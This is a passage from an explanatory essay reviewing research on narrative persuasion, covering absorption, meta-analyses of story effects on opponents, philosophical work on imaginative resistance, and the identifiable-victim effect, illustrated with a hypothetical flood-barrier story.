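A better experiment would vary absorption and plausibility independently and count real errors. Suppose a story contains ten false details about flood barriers and ten true ones that sound equally surprising. Less absorbed readers circle ten details and more absorbed readers circle four, roughly as in Green and Brock's Experiment 2. If the less absorbed readers circled eight of the false details and the more absorbed readers only two, absorption has probably made errors harder to spot. If both groups circled four false details,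 and the less absorbed readers also circled six true ones, the more absorbed readers have judged the story better.

The researcher would need to make the story more gripping without changing its claims or distracting readers. One version could reveal on the first page that a child is asleep in the street below the barrier, while another mentions her only near the end. Each would come in two forms, one with the ten false details and one with them corrected. Several weeks beforehand, participants would answer questions about barriers to show which errors each of them could recognise. The researcher would then assign participants to versions at random. Some would press a key whenever something seemed wrong, to record objections as they arose. Others would read without interruption and look for errors afterwards, because asking people to watch for mistakes may make them more critical.

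If absorption bypasses reason, people reading the more gripping version should miss more of the errors they could recognise, without wrongly marking fewer true details as false. The false details should also make that version lose less of its persuasive effect. If plausibility produces absorption, people should find as many errors in the gripping version as in the less gripping one, and the false details should make the story less absorbing, mainly for readers who know they are false.

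Both effects could appear in the same experiment. A reader might stop at an error in a slow chapter and miss a similar one during the flood. Even if absorption had no effect on how well people spot errors, some readers might still miss them. B would still object to the officials in the flood story, but A might accept everything about them, including the parts the author got wrong, because they behave as A expects.

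## Whether stories persuade people who start out opposed

Most researchers who study absorption pay little attention to what readers thought beforehand. But anyone who wants to change minds about the flood barrier needs to reach B, because A is already worried. Some researchers expect stories to work especially well on people like B, who would argue with a lecture on the same subject or avoid it.

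### Two theories of resistance

Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, wrote about entertainment that carries a message, such as a soap opera that promotes safe sex. In their extended elaboration likelihood model, which is mainly about counterarguing, viewers who are absorbed in the plot and identify with the characters should be less inclined to argue with the message. Identifying with a character means imagining oneself as that person and taking on their feelings and goals, which is hard to do while looking for faults in what they say. This should make the most difference for opponents, who normally raise the most objections.

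Emily Moyer-Gusé's 2008 entertainment overcoming resistance model covers seven kinds of resistance. These include counterarguing and reactance, which is people's urge to reassert their independence when someone seems to be telling them what to do. People may also avoid a message altogether, or accept it in general but feel sure the danger doesn't apply to them. Moyer-Gusé argued that a story can reduce reactance because it doesn't look like an attempt to persuade, and because viewers come to treat a character they like as a friend.

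Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010), in *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program*, tested parts of both theories. They showed 367 undergraduates either a television drama or a programme without a story, both about the difficulties of an unplanned teenage pregnancy. Students saw much less intent to persuade in the drama, with an average rating of 2.75, compared with 6.29 for the other programme. The drama made women, but not men, more likely to say they would practise safe sex.

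The researchers then looked at which reactions went together among the students who watched the drama. In the table, a coefficient of 0 means no relation, and a negative coefficient means that more of the first reaction went with less of the second.

| Reaction to the drama | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More absorbed | Less counterarguing | More counterarguing (0.20) |
| Identified more with the characters | Less counterarguing | Less counterarguing (−0.18) |
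| Saw more intent to persuade | More reactance | More reactance (0.17) |
| Felt more of a bond with the characters | Less reactance | Less reactance (−0.21) |
| Identified more with the characters | Felt more at risk | Not significant at first (0.14), but clear two weeks later (0.26) |
| Thought the characters were like themselves | Felt more at risk | No significant relation (−0.15, then −0.08) |

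The results largely supported the predictions about reactance, but not the one about absorption and counterarguing. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi suggest that the absorbed students may have been arguing with the characters about what to do next, rather than with the message, but they could not tell which from the questions they asked. Either way, students who counterargued more were not significantly less willing to practise safe sex.

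These students were also not opposed in the way B is. A student who thinks "it won't happen to me" already accepts that sex can lead to pregnancy and that pregnancy would be hard to cope with at nineteen. The drama only had to make students feel that it could happen to them. To be persuaded by the flood story, B would have to accept that competent-looking officials ignore warnings for years, which B thinks is false.

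### How large the effects are

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combines 77 experiments on film, television and radio stories, with 24,380 participants. In 63 of them, researchers compared people who received a story with people who received an unrelated message or none. On average, the story moved people 0.236 standard deviations towards its message. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who received the story would be closer to its message than about 59% of the comparison group, instead of 50%.

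The average effect was 0.322 in laboratories and 0.112 in field experiments, where the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.080 to 0.303, which includes zero. The two kinds of experiment used different stories and audiences, which may explain some of the gap. But people in a laboratory generally sit through whatever the researcher shows them, whereas B would be more likely to come across the flood story at home, with other things to do. The field figure is therefore probably the better guide to the story's effect on B.

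In an earlier meta-analysis, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) found somewhat larger effects. The correlation between receiving a story and holding beliefs that agreed with it was 0.17, and for attitudes it was 0.19 (roughly 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations). The medium did not change the size of the effect, so Rahmani and colleagues' results may well apply to written stories too.

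All of these comparisons test whether telling a story is better than saying nothing. To find out whether the story form matters, researchers have to give another group the same content without the story. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 such comparisons. The story's average advantage was 0.231, with an interval from −0.133 to 0.595. The interval includes zero, so stories may have no advantage over the same content in another form, although the best estimate is fairly large.

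The figures for beliefs are more discouraging. Stories moved beliefs by 0.316 compared with no message or an unrelated one. Their advantage over the same information in another form was 0.008, with an interval from −0.322 to 0.339. This may be because audiences learned facts from the stories that they would have learned equally well from a leaflet. The interval is too wide to confirm this, and the two figures come from different experiments.

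Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, reached a similar but more precise result. They combined 14 studies in which people received a single story or a single non-narrative message and answered questions both immediately and later. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and by 0.16 when measured again one day to six months later. The advantage was significant for attitudes and intentions at both times, but not for beliefs at either time (0.02 and 0.11). Twelve of the 14 studies were about health.

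Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage persists, but they also found that it was smaller in studies that waited longer to measure it, by 0.002 per day. They describe this as close to zero, but over sixty days it would add up to 0.12, most of the advantage. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference between immediate and delayed effects across studies, but nearly every study that measured the same story's effects at both times found a decline.

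### Stories against statistics

The same content can be presented without a story, as an argument, a list of instructions or a set of figures. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, compared figures with stories in health campaigns. Statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions. Their explanation is that statistics, beliefs and attitudes have more to do with thinking, while stories and intentions have more to do with feeling.

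*The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025), a review of 30 systematic reviews, found that stories had an overall advantage, but the evidence was mixed on whether they outperform statistics. A more recent meta-analysis on environmental messages, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), found that stories significantly increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on conditions.

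The reviews disagree about attitudes, where Oschatz and Marker find an advantage for stories and Zebregs and colleagues find one for statistics. The reviews agree more about intentions. Stories seem to be good at getting people to do something, but there is little sign that they change what people think is true better than statistics do.

### What the averages can hide

Few of these experiments report separate results for people who disagreed with the message beforehand, and an average can conceal what happened to them. Suppose that 70% of an audience already leans towards the story's message and moves a further 0.4 standard deviations towards it, while the other 30% are opponents and move 0.15 away from it:

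(0.7 × 0.4) − (0.3 × 0.15) = 0.235

This is almost exactly the average that Rahmani and colleagues found. The same average would result if everyone moved equally.

Their method could also have hidden cases where a film pushed its audience away from its message. When a study's authors made no prediction and the intended direction was unclear, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the effect and ignored its sign, so these cases would have counted as evidence that films persuade. This can only have raised the average effect, though not by much if such cases were rare.

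Rahmani and colleagues add that few stories in experiments have changed people's values broadly. Attitudes usually changed only on the issue the story was about. If frameworks are at least as hard to change as values, even a story that persuades opponents on its issue will probably leave their frameworks mostly unchanged.

### A crime drama and a drama about gay rights

Slater, Rouner and Long (2006), in *Television Dramas and Support for Controversial Public Policies*, come closer to testing whether stories persuade opponents. They asked 178 American students how conservative or liberal they were on politics, religion and social questions, then randomly assigned each to watch one of two television dramas, edited to about 35 minutes.

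One was an episode of *Law & Order* about the brutal murder of a woman. The suspect could face execution in another state, but the prosecutors keep the case in New York, and the victim's mother wants him to get the harshest punishment possible. The other drama was about Edith, an elderly woman whose partner Abby dies in hospital, where staff won't let Edith be with her. Abby's nephew then forces Edith out of the house she and Abby had shared.

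Afterwards, all the students said how likely they were to sign a petition or vote for a candidate in favour of the death penalty, and answered similar questions about gay marriage and partnership rights. On an 11-point scale, support for the death penalty averaged 6.36 among those who watched *Law & Order* and 5.26 among those who watched Edith's story. In the Edith group, more liberal students supported the death penalty less (a coefficient of −0.42), but in the *Law & Order* group this relation disappeared (0.09). The difference between the groups was therefore largest among the most liberal students, who would normally be the strongest opponents.

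Edith's story, however, did not raise support for gay rights, which averaged 6.98 among students who had watched it and 7.10 among those who hadn't. Conservatives were no more affected than liberals. The more liberal students were, the more they identified with Edith, became involved in her story and found it realistic. With *Law & Order*, none of these reactions depended significantly on politics.

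Reduced counterarguing doesn't explain why one drama worked and the other didn't. Of the thoughts students listed about the theme of *Law & Order*, only 12 went against its message and 259 supported it. For Edith's story, 17 went against the message and 346 supported it. Conservatives apparently raised few objections as they watched Edith lose her home, but they still didn't change their minds about gay marriage.

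Slater and colleagues suggest that *Law & Order* gave liberals a new way to look at the death penalty. Many of them already cared about violence against women, and the episode presented execution as a response to it. Among students who had watched Edith's story, the more liberal ones attached less importance to a safe, crime-free society (−0.35), while among those who had watched *Law & Order*, the more liberal ones attached more importance to it (0.22). If so, the episode worked by appealing to something its opponents already cared about, much as Galileo started from something his opponents already believed.

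Several features of the study weaken this result. Nobody watched a neutral programme, so part of the difference may have come from Edith's story, which could have reminded liberal students of their values and made them more opposed to the death penalty than usual. The researchers also didn't ask students about the death penalty beforehand, and being liberal is only a rough sign of opposing it. They measured support immediately after the programme, when a mother's grief was still fresh in students' minds. Support for a policy is also different from a factual belief, since a student could have become more willing to vote for the death penalty without changing their view of whether it deters murder.

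### Conversations, a radio drama and climate fiction

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran field experiments on immigration in which canvassers and voters exchanged personal stories. These conversations reduced hostile attitudes for several months, but otherwise similar conversations that relied on arguments did not. The effects were small, and they were on attitudes toward immigrants and immigration policy, not on factual beliefs such as how many immigrants commit crimes. Rahmani and colleagues connect this work with their finding that stories had a larger effect on prejudice than on other subjects, though that difference was significant only by a looser standard than usual.

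A canvasser's story also differs from most of those in the meta-analyses because it is supposed to be true and the canvasser tells it in person. The voter can ask questions and doesn't have to wonder whether a scriptwriter made up the ending.

Emily Kubin and her colleagues found that people respected political opponents more, and saw them as more rational, when the opponents supported a position with a personal experience, especially one of being harmed, than with facts. But people can come to respect a speaker more without changing their minds about the issue. If A told B about once being flooded out of a house, B might stop thinking of A as an alarmist but still trust the flood barrier.

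Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran a year-long field experiment in Rwanda, where some communities listened to a radio drama about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation drama changed some of listeners' behaviour and their sense of what other people considered acceptable, for example about marriage between groups, but it did little to change their personal beliefs. Someone who still distrusts another group may treat its members better if they think their neighbours now expect it. But this result may not be typical. Across the eight studies of perceived norms that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed, the average effect was only 0.058 and was not significant.

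Experiments with climate fiction come closest to testing factual beliefs. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues had Americans read short stories about climate change and found small changes in their beliefs and attitudes immediately afterwards, but these were no longer statistically significant a month later. Even the initial changes don't show whether the stories persuaded convinced sceptics, because the average can rise without the sceptics changing their views.

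### Backlash

Opponents may also move further away from a story's message, possibly because they notice that it is meant to persuade them. In Moyer-Gusé and Nabi's study, students who noticed an intention to persuade in a drama about teenage pregnancy reported more reactance. Students who watched the other programme saw much more intent to persuade, but this was not linked to reactance. The researchers suggest that people may resent a hidden attempt to influence them more than an open one. Alternatively, the students who felt most irritated may have been quicker to suspect a hidden motive.

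B might also move away for a reason other than reactance. Suppose B learns that a campaign group commissioned the flood story. A group that knew of real faults in the barrier would probably have published them, so B may think the group is twice as likely to commission fiction if the barrier is sound as if it is going to fail. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and B's estimate of the chance that the barrier will fail drops from 1% to about 0.5%. To a researcher this would look like backlash, but B has drawn a sensible conclusion by treating the story as evidence.

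The experiments so far show little sign of backlash. Edith's story didn't make conservatives noticeably more opposed to gay marriage, and state legislators who argued more with the story about childcare were responding to an open appeal for public spending. None of Rahmani and colleagues' average comparisons between stories and other messages was negative. These averages can't rule out backlash among the most determined opponents, who were probably a minority in most of the studies.

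### Who chooses to read

Opponents can also ignore a story, a choice that experiments usually don't give them. Schneider-Mayerson found in a survey that people who read climate fiction tended to be younger, more liberal and more concerned about climate change than people who didn't. A novel that would persuade sceptics may therefore not reach them.

Rahmani and colleagues think stories may do better here than other messages because people who would avoid a lecture may watch a drama. Reaching more of these people could matter more than how persuasive the story is. Suppose 1,000 people are sure the barrier is safe. If 50 read an engineer's report and each raises their estimate of the risk by two percentage points, the total change is 100 points. If 200 read the flood story and each raises their estimate by one point, the total is 200.

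The evidence for this is indirect. In several studies, participants enjoyed stories more than factual versions of the same material. Viewers of a narrative film about detecting cervical cancer, for instance, found it more interesting than a didactic film on the subject. But they had not chosen to watch either film, and most had no reason to object to what it said. No experiment in Rahmani and colleagues' review compared stories with other messages while also letting people decline them. Also, the opponents who choose a story may be the ones who already had doubts.

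### A trial that would settle the matter

A better trial would recruit only opponents. Several weeks beforehand, researchers would ask many people how likely the barrier is to fail, what they think of the officials and their critics, and what evidence would change their minds. They would keep those confident the barrier was safe, and record which of them simply lacked information and which rejected the story's assumptions about officials.

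The researchers would then ask each person to choose between the flood story, a report with the same information and something unrelated, such as a sports programme. They would give some people, picked at random, what they had chosen, and give the rest one of the three at random. Rahmani and colleagues recommend such designs because they show both who would choose a message and how it affects those who receive it. Here, the researchers could see whether the story affects people who would rather have watched the sports programme.

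The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people

The three randomly assigned groups would therefore need more than 4,700 opponents in total, and comparisons within those groups would need more. Slater and colleagues had 178 students of all political views.

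Everyone would answer the original questions again the next day and three months later. The researchers would report estimates of the danger, attitudes to the officials and respect for the critics separately, because a combined score could rise even if nobody thought the barrier was less safe. They would also need to ask what readers knew about the maintenance records. If the story and the report raised estimates of the danger equally, and only among people who had not known what was in those records, the information would be the likely cause. If only the story changed the views of people who knew the records and still rejected its picture of the officials, it would have persuaded opponents in a way that the report could not.

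## What it means when a reader cannot imagine the story as told

An opponent who agrees to read a story may still be unable to imagine it as told. B keeps wondering why no competent inspector has turned up, and can't quite believe in the officials as people. Philosophers study a more extreme version, imaginative resistance, in which a reader can't or won't imagine what a story asks them to. Most of their examples are moral, so they need some adapting to apply to a story about a flood barrier.

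### Hume's complaint about poets

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume noticed that readers adjust easily when princesses in old poems fetch water from the spring, or when the poets hold mistaken theories about the world. But when a poet describes vicious behaviour without any sign of blame, Hume wrote, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* credits Richard Moran with naming the phenomenon in 1994. Moran imagined a version of *Macbeth* in which the murder of Duncan is unfortunate only because it disturbs Macbeth's sleep. Audiences who accept the play's witches would balk at that. The same year, Walton discussed an invented narrator who says a woman called Giselda was right to kill her baby, because it was a girl.

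Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, asked why people find it comparatively hard to imagine worlds they consider morally deviant. An author can make mice talk in a story just by saying that they do, but when the author says that killing a baby girl was right, readers take this as the narrator's opinion and want to answer "That's what you think".

### Several puzzles in one sentence

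In *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility*, Weatherson (2004) looked at many such cases, including a short story of his own. In the story, Jack and Jill hold up traffic by arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. A driver called Craig shoots them, and traffic starts moving again. The story ends with the claim that Craig did the right thing.

Weatherson separated several puzzles about that sentence. The first is why the narrator can establish the traffic and the gun just by stating them, but can't make Craig's action right in the story the same way. The second is why readers fail to imagine that the action was right. The third is why the sentence jars when the shooting itself didn't, and the fourth is why such a sentence makes the story worse.

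Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014), in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, use the story of Oedipus to separate the first two puzzles, which are easy to confuse. Someone who reads only a plot summary accepts that Oedipus discovers he has married his mother, but may not imagine it. Someone absorbed in the play may imagine that he never finds out, without believing that this is what happens in the play.

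B accepts that the barrier fails in the flood story, because the author says so, and can picture the water coming down the street. B's trouble is mostly that the officials' behaviour jars and keeps interrupting B's absorption in the story.

### Cannot or will not

Some philosophers think readers can't imagine the Giselda story as told. Walton holds that whether an act is right depends on other facts about it, and that people can't imagine this dependence working differently. Weatherson extends this to any claim that is true because of more basic facts. On this view, once the story has settled what happened on the motorway, adding a sentence that says the shooting was right can't make it right.

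This explanation also covers cases unrelated to morality. Stephen Yablo's example is a five-fingered maple leaf that the author calls oval. Weatherson's is a television that is identical in every relevant way to an ordinary knife, and Walton's is a feeble knock-knock joke that the author insists is hilarious.

Gendler argued in 2000 that readers who resist a story are mainly unwilling to imagine it. She thought people can imagine impossible things, and she wrote a story in which twelve both is and isn't the sum of five and seven, which readers can imagine by attending to one part at a time. Her explanation of resistance starts from the way readers of realistic fiction carry facts between the story and the world. They assume real weather and manners when they read a novel about a San Francisco hospital, and they may learn a fact about thyroid disease from it. Readers refuse to imagine the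 Giselda story because it seems to recommend a view of real girls.

Unwillingness can't explain why readers fail to imagine a maple leaf as oval, since nobody objects on principle to calling a leaf oval. Unwillingness better explains why someone might decline to see Hitler as *Triumph of the Will* presents him, even if they could. Hume mentions both inability and impropriety, and one explanation need not cover every case. Stear (2015), in *Imaginative and Fictionality Failure*, complains that the word "resistance" already favours unwillingness.

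The difference between being unable to imagine a story and refusing to imagine it matters to anyone who wants to learn from their reaction. If the story's basic facts don't support the narrator's conclusions, the story is flawed, and a reader can find the flaw without knowing anything else about the subject. A refusal mainly shows what the reader thinks the author is trying to do.

Camp offers a third possibility, that readers resist a whole perspective rather than a particular statement. A Japanese paper, *想像的抵抗の問題について* (2021), develops a similar idea from Currie's work, and emphasises how readers are meant to imagine a story's events as well as what they are meant to imagine. This explanation fits B fairly well, because each sentence about the officials can be pictured on its own.

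### Experiments on genre

Doubters such as Cain Todd say that philosophers created the puzzle by writing bad sentences without context. *Morality Tales* (2011), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that fictional and actual moral horizons differ all the time. Liao and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers experience resistance and whether it depends on genre.

In their first study, students read a story in the style of a Greek myth, in which Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him forever. Her mother appeals to Zeus, who declares the trick just. The students rated, from 1 to 7, whether the trick was morally right in the world of the story and how easily they could imagine that it was okay. Those who personally disagreed with Zeus gave lower ratings on both questions (correlations of 0.50 and 0.39), as believers in imaginative resistance would expect.

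The researchers also asked 33 of the students how familiar they were with Greek mythology. The more familiar they were, the more readily they accepted that the trick was right in the story (a correlation of 0.52) and imagined it (0.54). With so few students, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Students who know the myths well may also differ from the others in many ways.

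The second study varied the genre directly. Thirty American adults, recruited online, read two versions of almost the same story. The researchers introduced one as part of a police procedural. In it, a preacher in Texas in 2010 announces that the youngest girl must die to bring back the light, and Mary hands over her newborn daughter. They introduced the other as an Aztec creation myth, in which a high priest says the sacrifice will renew the sun, and Ixchel hands over her newborn daughter. Participants rated their agreement with two statements about each mother, again from 1 to 7.

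| Statement | Police procedural | Aztec myth |
|---|---|---|
| The mother believed she did the right thing | 5.60 | 5.93 |
| In the world of the story, she did the right thing | 3.03 | 4.17 |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. Participants understood both mothers equally well, but were more willing to accept that Ixchel had actually done the right thing. The myth's average rating was still barely above the midpoint of 4, and ratings varied widely, so many participants must have resisted that version too.

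Liao and colleagues conclude that resistance is real and that context affects it. They acknowledge that the stories also differ in time and place, though they count setting as part of genre. The stories also differ in whether the sacrifice could work, which is harder to dismiss. In a myth, the gods may exist and the sun may need renewing, so the sacrifice could save everyone, but most readers of a Texas crime story will assume the preacher is deluded. Genre may therefore have changed what participants thought the sacrifice would achieve, without changing their moral principles.

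*Philosophical fictions* (2003), by the economist John Quiggin, notes a similar ambiguity in examples that philosophers use against consequentialism, the theory that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. Such examples ask readers to suppose that an act has good consequences when they know it would really have bad ones. A reader who objects may be rejecting the moral verdict or the supposed facts, and may not know which.

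### Readers who resist more than others

Some people resist far more than others. A researcher's blog post, also called *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, reports that when people hear about Giselda, their responses range from "I can imagine anything" to not even wanting to think about it. Black and Barnes (2017), in *Measuring the unimaginable*, developed a questionnaire to measure this resistance. People answered its items very consistently (its reliability was 0.92 out of a possible 1). They also studied how sensitivity to disgust influences resistance, and other researchers have looked for links with anxiety and psychopathy.

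Kim, Kneer and Stuart, in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, found that resistance depended on how weird a claim was, not on whether it was evaluative or descriptive, so the type of claim may matter less than philosophers first thought. A wildly implausible account of a committee meeting could then provoke resistance for much the same reason as an equally implausible moral verdict.

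### When the disagreement is about facts

Authors can change ordinary facts more or less as they like. In *Imaginative resistance without conflict*, Mahtani gives the example of a story in which packs of wolves roam the towns of England by 2010. Readers know this is false and accept it anyway. *An error concerning noses* discusses a story that presents noses as revealing character, and notes that Weatherson's explanation of why authors' authority fails wouldn't apply to it, because nothing about the concept of a nose prevents noses from revealing character in a story.

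The same is true of officials who ignore warnings for ten years. B thinks such officials are rare, but the idea of them is coherent. A and B should both object, however, if the author calls the inspectors thorough and also says that they never opened the hinge housing, because being thorough consists in doing things like opening the housing. They should also object if the narrator calls a character foolish for trusting the barrier when all the evidence she had was good. Weatherson includes claims about what it is reasonable to believe among those an author can't make true just by stating them.

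In psychology, Busselle and Bilandzic (2008) make a related distinction in *Fictionality and perceived realism in experiencing stories* between external realism, how well a story matches the actual world, and narrative realism, how well it holds together. In their account, readers begin by assuming that the story's world works like the real one and then track the differences. Knowing that a story is invented doesn't disturb them, but an inconsistency does. For example, readers of a story set in East Berlin in the 1960s might not notice the telephones unless a policeman used a mobile.

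Busselle and Bilandzic also argue that readers have little reason to judge a story's realism while they can follow it without difficulty. If so, a reader may raise no objection to the flood story because they noticed nothing that clashed with what they already believed, not because they checked it and found it realistic.

The more a reader knows about a story's subject, the more there is for the story to clash with. In the study that used a story about a gay man visiting a college fraternity, students with relevant experience tended to be more absorbed, and the more absorbed students found the story more realistic. But absorption also went with agreement among students without that experience, who had less to check the story against. Busselle and Bilandzic point out that absorption could also make a story seem authentic, so the ratings can't show whether absorption or perceived realism came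 first.

### Whether resistance counts against a story

A reader's resistance is evidence against one of a story's premises if the reader is more likely to resist when that premise is false than when it is true. Suppose an engineer who has worked on flood barriers resists 60% of false claims about how inspections work and 6% of true ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. A reader who has never been near a barrier might resist 30% of false claims and 25% of true ones, a ratio of 1.2, because much of what happens in a control room sounds odd to an outsider. If both readers start at even odds on a claim and both resist it, the engineer should put the chance that it is false at about 91%, and the outsider at about 55%.

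The engineer's lack of resistance is also better evidence than the outsider's. The engineer lets 40% of false claims and 94% of true ones pass, so a passage that doesn't bother the engineer is somewhat more likely to be right. The outsider lets nearly the same share of each pass, 70% of false claims and 75% of true ones. If Green and Brock are right that absorbed readers lose track of contradicting facts, even the engineer's lack of resistance is weaker evidence during a gripping chapter than during a dull one.

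Genre can remove a reader's resistance to a story without making its events more probable. In *Imaginative Resistance, Narrative Engagement, Genre*, Liao argues that real-world norms constrain the imagination by default, but genre conventions can free it. If the publisher released the flood story as a disaster thriller, B might stop objecting to the officials, because officials in disaster thrillers usually ignore warnings, but the inspectors at the real barrier would be no less careful. A's ease with the story may also come partly from watching disaster films. Liao and colleagues think that genre expectations form quickly and people seldom notice them, so A would find this hard to rule out by introspection.

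Prejudice can also make readers resist a story. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences come to side with Walter White, the chemistry teacher who becomes a drug lord in *Breaking Bad*, but find it much harder to side with an equally ruthless woman such as Amy Dunne in *Gone Girl*, because she breaks gender norms as well as moral ones. A reader who can't believe in a young woman as the barrier's chief engineer may be resisting for a similar reason. Other readers may resist out of habit, if the consistency that Black and Barnes found extends to other kinds of stories. When someone resists most stories, their resistance to this one gives little information.

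### Finding the step and the premise

A reader can learn more from resisting a story by finding the step where belief fails, and then the premise about the world that this step contradicts. Some resistance fades as one reads on. Liao and colleagues describe a magical realist novel in which a character is literally washed into the world on a tide of tears. Readers may find this jarring at first but accept it once they have learned the book's rules.

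Suppose B stops believing the story in chapter four, when an inspector signs the report without opening the hinge housing and nobody finds out for ten years. B needs to turn "That's unrealistic" into a claim that someone could check, such as "If an inspector skipped the housing, an auditor would discover it within a year." B can then ask how often anyone audits the inspections. If audits happen every twelve years, B was mistaken. If independent auditors open the housing every spring, B has a good reason to reject that step in the story, and A should give it up as well, though the barrier might still fail in some other way.

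Sometimes the premise concerns only the story. The step may contradict what the author said about the inspectors in chapter one, or break a convention, such as the rule that the heroine survives. In either case, B learns nothing about real barriers.

B may also be unable to name a premise. Adam Green connects imaginative resistance with moral dumbfounding, in which people have a strong moral reaction but can't clearly explain why. He thinks this happens when a story treats something as open to discussion that their community considers unacceptable. A story about negligent officials could have a similar effect among people who think well of their own. But an experienced gate operator may also sense that something is wrong with the order of the alarms before being able to say what it is. Changing details one at a time can help identify the problem. If B would believe the chapter with a private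 contractor in place of the city's inspectors, B's premise is about public officials. If B would still not believe it, the trouble may be with the ten years.

A should also try this on steps that caused no difficulty. In Jean Craighead George's *My Side of the Mountain*, a fourteen-year-old runs away to live in a hollow tree. His father eventually finds him, is impressed, and goes home the next day without him. The philosopher Bradford Skow reports that he never questioned the father's behaviour when he first read the book. He thinks readers resist a moral judgement only when the question of whether it is correct is prominent. A could make it prominent by asking, at each ignored warning, who else would have seen the report and what they stood to lose by keeping quiet.

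B may find that the inspector in chapter four, the mayor in chapter five and the committee in chapter eight all contradict the same premise, that competent officials act on warnings. B then has one objection to the story rather than three, which the barrier's records of past warnings could support or undermine. If B's premise is instead that no invented story can bear on an engineering question, the records won't help, because B would be objecting to using the story as evidence and not to anything in it.

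## What one identified person's case shows

A reader who won't accept an invented story as evidence may still accept a true one. Charities and newspapers often tell true stories about one named person, partly because they expect people to care more about that person than about thousands of strangers. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect, the claimed tendency to help one identified person more than victims who are unidentified or described only by statistics. It became a classic finding, but recent replications have cast serious doubt on it.

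### A life and a statistic

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted how people respond to one identified person in need and to a small rise in deaths among unnamed patients. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, quote his example of a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. People mail so many small coins to help her that they swamp the post office. But if they read that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

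The usual real-life example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours down a well in Texas in 1987. Her family received over $700,000 in the months after her rescue. Jenni and Loewenstein say that a similar amount spent on preventive care could save hundreds of children.

Schelling's girl differs from the hospital patients in at least three ways. She is one person, donors know which person they would be helping, and they know something about her. These features usually occur together, but they don't have to. Rescuers may know that someone is inside a particular car without knowing anything else about them. A newspaper may print photographs and life stories of eight trapped miners. A charity may describe a typical victim in vivid detail without referring to a particular person.

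Jenni and Loewenstein tried to test vividness separately. They described a road accident in which the victim needed a helicopter rescue. In one version the victim was "a person", and in the other she was a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Of 85 people who rated both rescues, 64 thought them equally important, 13 put the anonymous victim first and eight put the secretary first. But two sentences about a secretary are much less vivid than days of television coverage, and nobody had to give any money.

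The proportion of people at risk who could be saved made a clearer difference. Forty-four people thought it was more important to save all 25 people who die each year at one road junction than to save 25 of the 50,000 who die each year on all American roads. Thirteen thought the opposite, and 29 saw no difference. An identified victim is an extreme case because she is the only member of the group at risk, so saving her saves the whole group.

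### A victim already chosen

Even a first name may suggest a victim's age, sex or background, so donors may respond to that information rather than to the fact that the victim is a particular person. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) avoided this problem by telling donors nothing about the victim.

In their laboratory experiment, students received $10 each, and half of them then lost it by drawing cards. Those who kept their money could share it with someone who had lost theirs. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Nobody learned who their partner was. Students who already had a number gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the others. About the same share of each group gave nothing, so the difference was in how much the givers gave.

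In a second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh earned $5 for a survey and could donate any of it to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. Everyone read descriptions of the same four families. People gave an average of $2.93 when a letter said that the charity had already chosen one of the families, and $2.33 when it said that the charity would choose one later. Nobody learned which family it was.

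Vivid details can't explain these differences, because both groups had the same ones. But the statistical evidence is fairly weak, especially for the donations to Habitat for Humanity (p = 0.05). Small and Loewenstein also couldn't explain the effect. When they showed the letters to 42 other students, those who read about a family already chosen did not report significantly more sympathy or responsibility.

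### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, compared appeals for one sick child with appeals for eight. Some participants also saw names, ages and pictures. Identifying a single child led to considerably larger contributions, but identifying all eight had essentially no effect. People also reported the most distress when they read about one identified child. Because the details that identified the children also made them more vivid, the experiment does not separate the effects of identification and vividness.

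Kogut and Ritov also tested real donations, and in some experiments they let people compare the appeals. People who saw only one appeal gave more if it was for a single identified child than if it was for a group, but those who could give to either gave similar amounts to each. Comparison may have a similar effect on the fundraising site GoFundMe, where visitors see many appeals side by side. *Compassion for all* reports that projects there raised more when they seemed to help more people, after allowing for some other differences between the projects.

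The number of victims can affect how much people help, even when identifying a victim doesn't. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people, found that people tended to offer less help as the number in need rose, an effect called compassion fade. This is evidence that people help one victim more readily than many, but not that knowing who a victim is makes them more generous.

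### Thinking about the numbers

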